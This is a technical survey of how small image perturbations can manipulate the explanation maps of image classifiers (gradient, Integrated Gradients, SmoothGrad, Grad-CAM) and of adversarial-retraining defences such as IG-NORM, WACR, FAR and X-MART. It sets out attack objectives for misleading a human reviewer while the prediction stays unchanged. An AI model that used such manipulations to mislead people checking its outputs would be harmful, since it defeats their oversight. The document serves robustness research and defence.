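# Adversarial retraining as a defence against manipulated model explanations

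## What explanation maps are and how they can be manipulated

An explanation map is a set of scores, one for each feature of an input, showing how much that feature mattered to a machine-learning model's prediction. In image classification the features are pixels, and software usually draws the map as a heat map over the image. A doctor might look at such a map to see which part of a scan led a model to call a growth malignant. An engineer might use one to find out why a model keeps making the same mistake. Both rely on the map staying roughly the same when nothing important about the image has changed. From 2017 on, researchers showed that the maps for ordinary neural networks often change anyway. Someone can alter an image too slightly for a person to notice and get a completely different map without changing the model's decision.

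One proposed defence is adversarial retraining, in which the developer attacks their own model and trains it further on the altered inputs until the attack mostly stops working. The technique comes from earlier work on inputs that cause wrong predictions. Researchers disagree about whether explanations need their own version of the technique, and about whether a map that no longer changes under attack is any more accurate.

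### Four ways to compute a map

A classifier is a function with parameters $\theta$ (in a neural network, the weights) that turns an input $x$ into a list of scores $F(x)$, one per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction, and $f(x)$ is its score. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the list of partial derivatives of $f$, one per input feature. Each entry measures how fast the score rises or falls when that feature alone changes slightly.

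An explanation method is a procedure that computes a map $h(x)$ from a model and an input. The simplest one is the plain gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied to deep image classifiers:

$$h(x) = \nabla f(x)$$

Their reasoning starts from a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of the weight $w_i$ is plainly the importance of pixel $i$. A deep network is far from linear. But close to any particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the entries of the gradient. Computing them takes a single backward pass through the network. (In practice people take absolute values, and for colour images the largest value across the three channels.)

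One trouble with the gradient is that it is purely local. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ for positive $z$ and zero otherwise. This function climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no importance, although $x$ is the only input there is. Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline input $x'$ (for images, usually a black one) to the actual input:

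$$h_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The scores then sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In the example, the slope is 1 along half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 along the rest, so $x$ gets a score of $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which is the whole change in the output.

Gradients are also noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved an image along a short line towards another that looks identical to a person. The model classified every image on the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated sharply. They proposed averaging the map over $n$ copies of the image with random noise $\xi_j$ of standard deviation $\sigma$ added:

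$$h(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \xi_j), \qquad \xi_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Judging by eye, they found that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well and that using more than 50 copies changed little.

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, leaves the pixels alone and works at the last convolutional layer of the network. That layer holds a stack of small grids $A^k$, each responding to some visual pattern and keeping a rough record of where in the image the pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over the $Z$ positions of each grid to get a weight, adds up the weighted grids and drops the negative values:

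$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

The resulting map is coarse (14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used), and software enlarges it to the size of the image.

### Faithfulness and stability

Faithfulness is how accurately a map reflects what the model's prediction depends on, and stability is how little the map changes when the input changes slightly. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) lists both among the things a trustworthy map needs, and formal measures exist for each.

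An explanation map can be stable without being faithful to the model, and vice versa. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, describe a model that produces the same map for every input. No attack can change that map, but it is worthless. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, point out that when an attacker changes an image and the gradient map changes with it, the new map is still the correct gradient at the new image. An unstable map need not be unfaithful, because the model's local sensitivity differs between the two images.

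In *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) argue that an explanation map should stay stable when a small change to the input leaves the model's decision the same, but should change significantly when a small change flips the decision. If the map stayed stable in the second case, it would hide something the user needs to know.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

An explanation attack is a small input change $\delta$ that someone chooses with its effect on the map in mind. In the most studied version the attacker wants the map to move and everything else to stay where it is:

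$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(h(x+\delta),\, h(x)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad \|F(x+\delta) - F(x)\| \le \rho$$

Here $D$ is some distance between maps, $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single input value, and $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$ are small limits. Hahnemann and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Ghorbani and colleagues used a looser condition on the output, requiring only that the predicted class stay the same. Under the stricter condition, the manipulation is also hard to notice for a user who watches the class probabilities.

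An attacker with a particular map $h^t$ in mind minimises the distance to $h^t$ instead. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, did this by turning the limit on the output into a penalty with weight $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = \|h(x+\delta) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|F(x+\delta) - F(x)\|^2$$

They lowered this loss by gradient descent, as in training a network, but changed the image's pixels instead of the weights.

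The map already contains a first derivative of the network, so gradient descent on the map requires second derivatives. Most image networks use ReLU units, which make them piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the descent gets no signal from the map term. Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues both solved this by replacing each ReLU with softplus, $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, which has a rounded corner that gets sharper as $\beta$ grows. They computed the attack on the smoothed network, and the altered image also worked on the original one.

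All of this assumes an attacker who knows the model's weights and the explanation method. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* that this assumption is realistic, because an attacker who can only query a model may be able to train a substitute and attack that. Someone who can tamper with the model itself has further options, which Baniecki and Biecek (2023) treat as a separate class of attack in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*.

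Attackers can want different things from the prediction and from the map, and Hahnemann and colleagues sort the combinations as follows.

| Attack | Prediction | Explanation map |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only (ordinary adversarial example) | altered | ignored |
| Prediction-preserving | preserved | altered |
| Explanation-preserving | altered | preserved |
| Dual | altered | altered |
| Explanation-only | ignored | altered |

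In attacks that change the map, the attacker can either make it as different as possible from the original (an untargeted attack) or make it resemble a chosen map (a targeted attack).

A prediction-preserving attack makes the explanation map misleading without changing the model's prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a clinician who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy. The diagnosis is correct, so the label gives no sign that the map is wrong, and the clinician takes the biopsy from the wrong place. An untargeted attack is probably enough to make explanations look unreliable, but steering someone to a particular spot requires a targeted one.

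An explanation-preserving attack suits someone who wants a wrong prediction and expects a human to check the map. Noppel and Wressnegger note in *SoK* that progress in explanation methods had raised hopes of using them to uncover attacks. Zhang and colleagues give that hope some basis by showing that an ordinary adversarial example, which isn't designed to control the map, can produce a map so unlike the original that an analyst would easily spot the difference. An explanation-preserving attack removes that clue by keeping the map close to the original.

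In a dual attack, both the prediction and the explanation map are wrong. The attacker can make the map support the false class or draw the analyst's attention to irrelevant features. Hahnemann and colleagues suggest that a confused analyst may eventually give up and accept the model's answer.

Zhang and colleagues introduced attacks that control both the prediction and the explanation map. Their loss has one term for the distance to a chosen class and another for the distance to a chosen map. The attack is explanation-preserving if the chosen map is the original image's own, and dual if it is some other map. The approach worked against four families of explanation methods, on standard benchmarks and on a skin cancer classifier.

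Balancing the two terms takes some care. Hahnemann and colleagues first tried to make the model as wrong as possible about the true class while pulling the Grad-CAM map towards a square. The usual prediction loss, cross-entropy, keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer, so it outweighed the map term. On undefended models for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, the fooling rate (the share of attacked images whose map came close enough to the square to count as fooled) was about 23%. When they instead targeted the wrong class that already had the highest score, the fooling rate rose to 99% and accuracy on the attacked images fell to zero.

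### The first demonstrations

Ghorbani and colleagues used a pretrained network and 512 photographs it classified correctly, all from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They attacked the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes scores backwards through the network relative to a reference input. One attack lowered the scores of the pixels that had been most important, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third concentrated importance in a region they chose. In a picture of a trailer truck, they moved the importance from the truck to a cloud above it. The predicted classes did not change, and the confidence barely changed. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

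In the control condition, each pixel was randomly made 8 brightness steps brighter or darker. The 1,000 most important pixels before and after this change overlapped by less than 30% on average. Deliberate attacks did much more damage, but the maps were fragile even under random changes.

Dombrowski and colleagues showed that an attacker can control what an explanation map displays. They altered a picture of a dog so that its explanation map matched that of a cat, and in another case made the map spell out that it had been manipulated. They ran the attack on 100 images for each of six explanation methods, with a few thousand descent steps per image. No image changed class, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. Results were comparable on three other network architectures. None of these networks had any defence, so the experiments don't show how hard the vulnerability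 is to fix.

### Why such a small change is enough

For a gradient map the explanation lies in curvature, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the input moves. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of $f$, measures it. For a small step $\delta$,

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta, \qquad f(x+\delta) - f(x) \approx \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

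When the input moves by a small step, curvature changes the gradient map by the curvature times the step length, but it changes the model's output by only half the curvature times the step length squared. For example, if the step length is 0.01 and the curvature along the step is 100, the gradient changes by 1, while curvature contributes only 0.005 to the output. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient map is the same for every input and can't be manipulated by changing the input.

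A function of two features makes this concrete:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.05\,\sin(100\,x_2), \qquad \nabla f = \big(1,\; 5\cos(100\,x_2)\big)$$

At $x_2 = 0$ the gradient is $(1, 5)$, so $x_2$ looks five times as important as $x_1$. At $x_2 = 0.0157$ the gradient is about $(1, 0)$, so $x_2$ looks irrelevant, even though the output has changed by only 0.05.

The approximation $H\delta$ gives no change when the Hessian is evaluated at the starting point, because the only entry that is not always zero, $-500\sin(100\,x_2)$, is zero there. Averaging the Hessian over the path makes the formula exact. The average is about $-318$, and $-318 \times 0.0157$ is about $-5$, the drop in the second entry.

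An attacker can also lower $x_1$ by 0.05 to cancel the rise in the output exactly. Since the gradient does not depend on $x_1$, the map still goes from $(1,5)$ to $(1,0)$. Dombrowski and colleagues base their theory on the same geometry. All inputs with the same output form a surface, the gradient at each point is perpendicular to that surface, and the attacker moves the input along it. In the example the surface is a tightly rippled line, and its perpendicular turns by about 79 degrees within a quarter of a ripple. They prove that, between two nearby points on the surface, the normalised gradient can change by at most the largest curvature times the distance along the surface. For a softplus network, the largest curvature is at most $\beta$ times a constant that depends on the weights. A ReLU network is the limiting case of very large $\beta$, where the gradient is constant within each flat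 piece and jumps at the creases. Because the theorem gives only an upper limit, low curvature guarantees a steady map, but high curvature allows a large change without guaranteeing one.

The ripple can also be much smaller than 0.05. If its height is ten times smaller and its frequency ten times higher, the gradient still swings by 5, but the output change and the step an attacker needs both shrink tenfold. Someone who checks only the model's outputs could easily miss the ripple.

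Averaging helps in this example. With a baseline of $(0,0)$ and $x_1 = 1$, Integrated Gradients gives $(1, 0)$ before the step and $(1, 0.05)$ after it. SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.03$ and many copies gives about $(1, 0.06)$ before and $(1, 0)$ after. Averaging is less reliable in real networks, where Dombrowski and colleagues successfully manipulated Integrated Gradients. The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM, because its map combines activations with gradients taken at an inner layer. The same intuition plausibly carries over, though, and Hahnemann and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as particularly vulnerable.

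Ghorbani and colleagues also point to the large number of pixels in an image. They consider a one-layer model $f(x) = g(w \cdot x)$ and an attacker who moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The relative change in the gradient is then roughly $\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1\, g''/g'$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are similar in size and $w$ has length 1, that sum is about the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 390 for a 224-by-224 colour photograph. Their experiments agree with this at least in direction, since the CIFAR-10 maps were harder to disturb than the ImageNet ones.

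The one-layer model can't show how pixels get reordered, though, because the relative change is the same for every pixel. The map gets brighter or dimmer, but the ranking of pixels stays the same. Reordering them takes a function whose curvature differs between directions, as in the two-feature example. The one-layer model's map and prediction are also most sensitive to the same direction. In a deeper network, over 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the two directions tended to be orthogonal. Random directions in a space that large are nearly orthogonal too, so the result mainly indicates that the two are largely unrelated. This makes it easier for an attacker to change the map without changing the prediction.

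### Ordinary adversarial training

The defence against wrong predictions came first. Ordinary adversarial training means training on inputs that an attack has altered to cause wrong predictions, with the correct labels attached. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as two nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

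$L$ is the prediction loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label $y$ a low probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. In the inner maximisation, an attacker looks for the allowed change to an input that increases the loss most. In the outer minimisation, the developer looks for parameters that keep this worst-case loss low. Training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, the developer attacks the current model, then adjusts the weights as in normal training, using the altered images instead of the originals.

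Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent, which despite its name climbs the loss here:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L\big(\theta, x^{(t)}, y\big)\Big)$$

Each round computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then limits each pixel's total change to $\varepsilon$. To check whether this attack misses much worse ones, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different altered images with very similar losses. This doesn't rule out a much worse attack, but it suggests that gradient-based methods would struggle to find one. Adversarial training reduces the problem, but their trained CIFAR-10 model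 still classified only 46% of images correctly under their strongest attack.

The same procedure works for the explanation attack if the attacker uses a loss that includes a map term, but it takes more steps. Hahnemann and colleagues used 7 steps per image for ordinary adversarial training. When they attacked both the prediction and the map, accuracy reached its minimum early, but the distance to the target map took at least 200 steps to level off.

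The training objective of Mądry and colleagues rewards a model for predicting the right label within $\varepsilon$ of each training image, but it contains no term for the explanation map. As the rippled function shows, a model's output can be nearly constant over a region where its gradient oscillates. Bhusal and colleagues also note that stable predictions do not guarantee a smooth gradient. A model could therefore in principle resist every attack on its predictions and still have explanation maps that an attacker can manipulate.

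## The case for training on manipulated explanations

If a model can resist every attack on its predictions and still have explanation maps that an attacker can manipulate, the obvious remedy is to include the maps in the training loss. Hahnemann and colleagues note that adversarial training mainly works against the kinds of attack used in training. Ordinary adversarial training uses only one kind, a search for inputs that raise the prediction loss. An input that changes the map but preserves the prediction barely affects that loss, so the search is unlikely to find it, and if it did, the weight update would have almost nothing to correct. On this view, a developer who wants stable maps has to attack the maps during training and penalise the resulting changes.

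There is some evidence that resistant predictions don't guarantee stable maps. Bhusal and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training can make maps less stable under changes that preserve the prediction. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, trained CIFAR-10 models with TRADES, a form of ordinary adversarial training that lets the developer choose how much weight to give resistance. Between the lowest and highest settings, accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 35%, and the attacked maps ended up further from the attacker's target, but they had also started further away. On average the attacker closed 40% of the distance at the lowest setting and 38% at the highest, so by that measure the maps were barely harder to move.

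In another experiment they added a penalty on map changes under random noise. The penalty made the maps easier to manipulate but did not affect how well the predictions resisted attack, which again suggests that these are two separate properties. The harm to the maps is awkward for the case made here. One possible reply is that random noise is a poor substitute for an attack, and that training should use actual attacks.

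### Robust Attribution Regularization

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, built such a loss around Integrated Gradients. Write $\ell(x)$ for the prediction loss on input $x$ with its correct label, and $\tilde{x} = x + \delta$ for the altered input. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell(x) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} s\big(\mathrm{IG}(x, \tilde{x})\big)\Big], \qquad \mathrm{IG}_i(x,\tilde{x}) = \delta_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \ell(x + t\delta)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

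The first part is the usual loss on clean data. In the second part, an attacker picks the altered input that makes the map term largest. The size function $s$ turns the list of pixel scores into one number, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that number. Unlike in the usual Integrated Gradients, the path starts at the clean image instead of a black one, and the function is the prediction loss instead of the class score.

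The reason for this choice is completeness, which means that the scores add up to $\ell(\tilde{x}) - \ell(x)$ and so divide the change in the loss among the pixels. If $s$ adds up the scores and $\lambda = 1$, the objective becomes $\ell(x) + \ell(\tilde{x}) - \ell(x) = \ell(\tilde{x})$ at the worst altered input, which is the objective of Mądry and colleagues. Ordinary adversarial training therefore already exerts some control over the map, but it can be weak because positive and negative scores cancel in the sum. Adding up absolute values instead (the 1-norm) prevents the cancellation.

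Treating the rippled function $x_1 + 0.05\sin(100\,x_2)$ as the loss shows the difference. An attacker starts at $(1, 0)$, raises $x_2$ by 0.0157 and lowers $x_1$ by 0.05 to keep the output constant. The scores are $-0.05$ for $x_1$ and $+0.05$ for $x_2$. They sum to zero, so a loss that depends only on the sum does not penalise them, even though their 1-norm is 0.1.

In the same example, if the ripple is ten times smaller and ten times faster, the attacker's scores shrink to $\pm 0.005$, but the plain gradient swings as far as before. A model can therefore have a very small penalty and still have an unstable gradient map. The method protects Integrated Gradients, and any benefit to other explanation methods is a side effect.

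Even for Integrated Gradients the match is imperfect, because users normally see maps computed from a black image, and the change in those maps does not always equal $\mathrm{IG}(x,\tilde{x})$. For $f = x_1 x_2$ and a step from $(1,1)$ to $(1,2)$, the user's map goes from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(1, 1)$, a change of 0.5 for each feature. The direct path instead gives scores of 0 and 1, which have the same total, as completeness requires.

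Chen and colleagues trained two variants:

$$\text{IG-NORM:}\quad \ell(x) + \lambda \max_{\delta} \|\mathrm{IG}(x,\tilde{x})\|_1$$

$$\text{IG-SUM-NORM:}\quad \max_{\delta}\Big\{\ell(\tilde{x}) + \beta\,\|\mathrm{IG}(x,\tilde{x})\|_1\Big\}$$

IG-NORM keeps the prediction loss on the clean image, and its attacker tries to increase only the map term. IG-SUM-NORM adds a map penalty to ordinary adversarial training, and its attacker tries to increase both the prediction loss and the penalty. IG-NORM also gives some protection to predictions, because a sum of absolute values is at least as large as the plain sum, so with $\lambda = 1$ its loss can never be lower than that of Mądry and colleagues.

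Training alternates between an attack by projected gradient descent and a weight update, as before. An average over points on the path replaces the integral, with 5 or 10 points during the attack and 50 during the weight update. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attack took 40 steps of 10 points each, so each image needed 400 gradients before each weight update.

With only one point, the clean image, the penalty becomes $\sum_i |\delta_i\, \partial \ell/\partial x_i|$. Its largest value is $\varepsilon$ times the 1-norm of the gradient, which the developer can compute without running an attack. Chen and colleagues point out that this recovers the much older idea of penalising the size of the input gradient.

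### The one-layer case

For a single-layer model, IG-NORM and ordinary adversarial training are equivalent. Suppose the two classes are labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and the loss is $\ell(x) = g(-y\, w\cdot x)$, where $g$ is differentiable, convex and never decreases. In logistic regression, for example, $g(z) = \ln(1 + e^z)$. Let $z = -y\,w\cdot x$ be the starting point and $u = -y\,w\cdot\delta$ the attacker's shift. The loss then moves from $g(z)$ to $g(z+u)$.

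At a point $t$ of the way along the path, the derivative of the loss with respect to pixel $i$ is $-y\,w_i\,g'(z + tu)$. Integrating gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,\tilde{x}) = -y\,w_i\delta_i \int_0^1 g'(z+tu)\,dt = -y\,w_i\delta_i\cdot\frac{g(z+u) - g(z)}{u}$$

The fraction is the average slope of $g$ between $z$ and $z+u$. It is the same for every pixel and never negative, so it comes out of the 1-norm:

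$$\|\mathrm{IG}(x,\tilde{x})\|_1 = \Big(\sum_i |w_i\delta_i|\Big)\cdot\frac{g(z+u)-g(z)}{u}$$

The sum in brackets is at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, when every pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$. Because $g$ is convex, the average slope never falls as $u$ grows, and $u$ is also at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. The choice $\delta_i = -y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)$ maximises both factors at once. The bracket then equals $u$ and cancels the denominator, which leaves $g(z + \varepsilon\|w\|_1) - g(z)$. Adding the clean loss $g(z)$ with $\lambda = 1$ gives

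$$g\big(-y\,w\cdot x + \varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)$$

Ordinary adversarial training maximises $g(z+u)$ directly, which gives the same expression. This training is a form of soft-margin training, in which an example gets a low loss only if it clears the decision boundary by some margin, and the loss rises gradually for examples that don't. The margin here is $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, the most an attacker can change the score.

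The two objectives coincide because the worst alteration pushes every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, so all the scores are positive or zero and none cancel. In a deep network, the alteration that raises the loss most may not be the one that changes the map most. Given the theorem, the map term looks like a natural extension of ordinary adversarial training, but the case for adding it applies only to models with more than one layer, because ordinary adversarial training achieves the same result for generalised linear models and takes less computation.

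### Treating pixels differently

Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020) objected in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* that Chen and colleagues penalise the same change equally on important and unimportant pixels, and consider only the map for the correct class. Sarkar and colleagues kept the IG-SUM-NORM attack, with $\beta = 1$, but replaced the penalty in the weight update with two new ones.

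One of them, the class attribution-based contrastive regulariser (CACR), concerns the shape of the maps. A softmax turns the altered image's Integrated Gradients map for the correct class into a distribution over pixels, $P_{\text{true}}$. Doing the same for the most probable wrong class gives $P_{\text{wrong}}$. With $U$ for the uniform distribution and KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, the penalty is

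$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CACR}} = \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P_{\text{wrong}}) - \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P_{\text{true}})$$

It is low when the wrong class's map spreads evenly over the image and the correct class's map concentrates on a few pixels. The reasoning is that an object usually fills only a small part of a picture. This assumption about what a good map looks like may be sensible for photographs of flowers, but it has no direct connection to whether the map changes.

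The weighted attribution change regulariser (WACR) does deal with movement. Let $a_i$ be a pixel's score on the clean image and $c_i$ the change in that score under attack:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WACR}} = \sum_{i:\; c_i \text{ opposes } a_i} |c_i| \;+ \sum_{i:\; c_i \text{ agrees with } a_i} |a_i\,c_i|$$

Changes that weaken or reverse a pixel's score count in full towards the penalty, while changes that reinforce it count in proportion to the original score. If a pixel's score is 0.8, a fall of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the penalty and a rise of 0.3 adds 0.24. For a pixel at 0.01, the same rise adds only 0.003, so an attacker who raises the scores of unimportant pixels adds almost nothing to the penalty. This fits poorly with the observation by Sarkar and colleagues that maps degrade most when low-scoring pixels change more than high-scoring ones. The weakness is partial, because moving importance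 away from an object also lowers the scores of the object's pixels, and those changes count in full.

The full training loss is $\ell(\tilde{x}) + \lambda(\mathcal{L}_{\text{CACR}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{WACR}})$ with $\lambda = 1$. Sarkar and colleagues left CACR out of the attack because it needs an extra map at every step. They report that training takes 20–25% longer than with the method of Chen and colleagues.

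### Any map and any distance

Everything so far depends on Integrated Gradients. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, removed that restriction. Their framework accepts any differentiable explanation map $h$, any smooth distance $D$ and any reference map $h^*$ that the developer wants the altered map to match:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{x}\Big\{\ell(x) + \lambda\max_{\delta} D\big(h(\tilde{x}), h^*(x)\big)\Big\} \quad\text{or}\quad \min_\theta \sum_{x}\max_{\delta}\Big\{\ell(\tilde{x}) + \lambda\, D\big(h(\tilde{x}), h^*(x)\big)\Big\}$$

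The objective on the left trains only the map to resist attack, while the one on the right also trains the prediction. Setting $\lambda = 0$ on the right gives ordinary adversarial training. Using the 1-norm as the distance on the left, with Integrated Gradients that start from the clean image, gives IG-NORM.

Ivankay and colleagues tested one version of each objective, AAT for the left and AdvAAT for the right. Both use Integrated Gradients with a black image as the baseline, so they compare the maps that a user would see. The distance is $(1 - r)/2$, where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the two maps. Pearson correlation is a smooth substitute for the usual test of stability, which is whether the ranking of the pixels changes. Gradient descent can't optimise the ranking directly because it changes only in jumps, when two pixels swap places. Pearson correlation also ignores overall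 brightness, so doubling every value in a map counts as no change.

AAT's attack stops as soon as the predicted class changes, so the model trains against prediction-preserving attacks. AdvAAT's attack has no such stopping rule and also tries to raise the prediction loss.

### What to use instead of a true map

The framework doesn't specify where the reference map should come from. Ordinary adversarial training uses the correct label that comes with every training image, but almost no dataset comes with correct explanation maps. Hahnemann and colleagues add that researchers disagree about whether such maps exist, and that maps drawn by people could force a model to reason in human categories, which may not be desirable.

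Chen and colleagues and Sarkar and colleagues compared the altered image's map with the clean image's map, as did Ivankay and colleagues in their experiments. Both maps come from the model being trained, so both can drift. Hahnemann and colleagues instead froze a copy of the model before adversarial training and used its maps of the clean images as labels. They extended three kinds of ordinary adversarial training this way.

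Below, $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities, $h$ the map of the model in training, $h_0$ the map of the original model, and CE the cross-entropy loss. The distance $D$ is the mean squared error. The simplest loss extends the training of Mądry and colleagues, which goes by the name PGD-AT:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{X-PGD-AT}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(p(\tilde{x}), y\big) + \lambda_e\, D\big(h(\tilde{x}), h_0(x)\big)$$

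One term trains the model to give the altered image its correct label, and the other trains it to reproduce the map that the original model gave the clean image. Hahnemann and colleagues call this equivalent to FAR. This holds for the general FAR framework if the developer chooses $h_0$ as the reference map, but AAT and AdvAAT used the current model's map for the clean image.

TRADES separates mistakes on clean images from mistakes that appear only under attack, and so does its extension:

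$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{X-TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(p(x), y\big) + \lambda_p\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde{x})\big) + \lambda_1 D\big(h(x), h_0(x)\big) + \lambda_2 D\big(h(x), h(\tilde{x})\big)$$

The cross-entropy term encourages accuracy on the clean image, and the KL term keeps the altered image's probabilities close to the clean one's. The $\lambda_1$ term keeps the new model's clean map close to the original model's, and the $\lambda_2$ term keeps the altered map close to the clean one.

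MART puts more weight on images that the model gets wrong:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}_{\text{X-MART}} = {}& \mathrm{BCE}\big(p(\tilde{x}), y\big) + \lambda_p\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde{x})\big)\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)\\ &+ \lambda_1 D\big(h(\tilde{x}), h_0(x)\big) + \lambda_2 D\big(h(x), h(\tilde{x})\big)\big(1 - D(h(x), h_0(x))\big)\end{aligned}$$

BCE stands for boosted cross-entropy, the loss MART uses, although Hahnemann and colleagues write "binary cross-entropy". It penalises both a low probability for the correct class and a high probability for the most likely wrong one. The factor $1 - p_y(x)$ is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The $\lambda_1$ term is the map term of X-PGD-AT, and the $\lambda_2$ term is a weighted version of the stability term of X-TRADES.

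That last weight seems to be reversed. MART gives the largest weight to the worst predictions, but $1 - D(h(x), h_0(x))$ is largest for clean maps that are already close to the original model's. Taken literally, the $\lambda_2$ term even gets smaller when the clean map drifts away. This probably matters little in practice, because the average distances between new and original clean maps were below 0.1 in these experiments, so the weight was typically above 0.9.

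The losses differ in what they compare:

| Loss | Altered map with original model's clean map | Clean map with original model's clean map | Altered map with same model's clean map |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG-NORM, IG-SUM-NORM | no | no | yes, via the change in the loss |
| WACR | no | no | yes |
| AAT, AdvAAT | no | no | yes |
| X-PGD-AT | yes | no | no |
| X-TRADES | no | yes | yes |
| X-MART | yes | only as a weight | yes |

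Comparisons within one model reward only stability, so a model that produced the same map for every input would satisfy them perfectly. Comparing the retrained model's maps with the original model's rules this out. However, if retraining makes the model rely on different features, its map should change, and the loss penalises that change.

Sarkar and colleagues checked how far training had moved the clean maps, although Hahnemann and colleagues write that earlier work never did so. Their loss has no term for this movement, but they compared each hardened model's maps with those of a normally trained model. On the Flower dataset the rank correlation was 0.90 for their own method, 0.80 for that of Chen and colleagues and 0.72 for ordinary adversarial training.

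A third option is to accept human guidance. A different group, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), argues in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* that a model can have perfectly stable maps and still rely on the background of the picture. Their loss penalises the distance from the clean Grad-CAM map to both the altered map and a mask of the regions that ought to matter. Their attack, however, is designed only to cause wrong predictions. The map is used in the weight update but not in the attack, so the model never trains against attempts to manipulate the map. Leaving the map out of the attack takes much less computation, and they report only 16% more training time.

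### The second-derivative problem

A developer who trains on gradient maps has to differentiate them with respect to the pixels during the attack and with respect to the weights during the update. In a ReLU network, only the pixel derivatives are zero. For example, if $f(x) = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ with $wx > 0$, the gradient map is $vw$, which changes with either weight but not with a small change to $x$. The weight update therefore still works, but the attack that should supply its training examples has no gradient to follow.

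How much of the signal disappears depends on the explanation method. With the plain gradient, all of it disappears. The scores of Chen and colleagues multiply the integral by $\delta_i$, which leaves the attacker some signal even without second derivatives. Grad-CAM maps also keep some signal because they contain the activations, which change with the pixels.

The usual solution is the softplus function that Dombrowski and colleagues used for their attacks. Its second derivative is a bump around zero with height $\beta/4$ and area 1 for any $\beta$. As $\beta$ grows, the bump approaches an infinitely narrow spike, which is how *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats the second derivative of ReLU.

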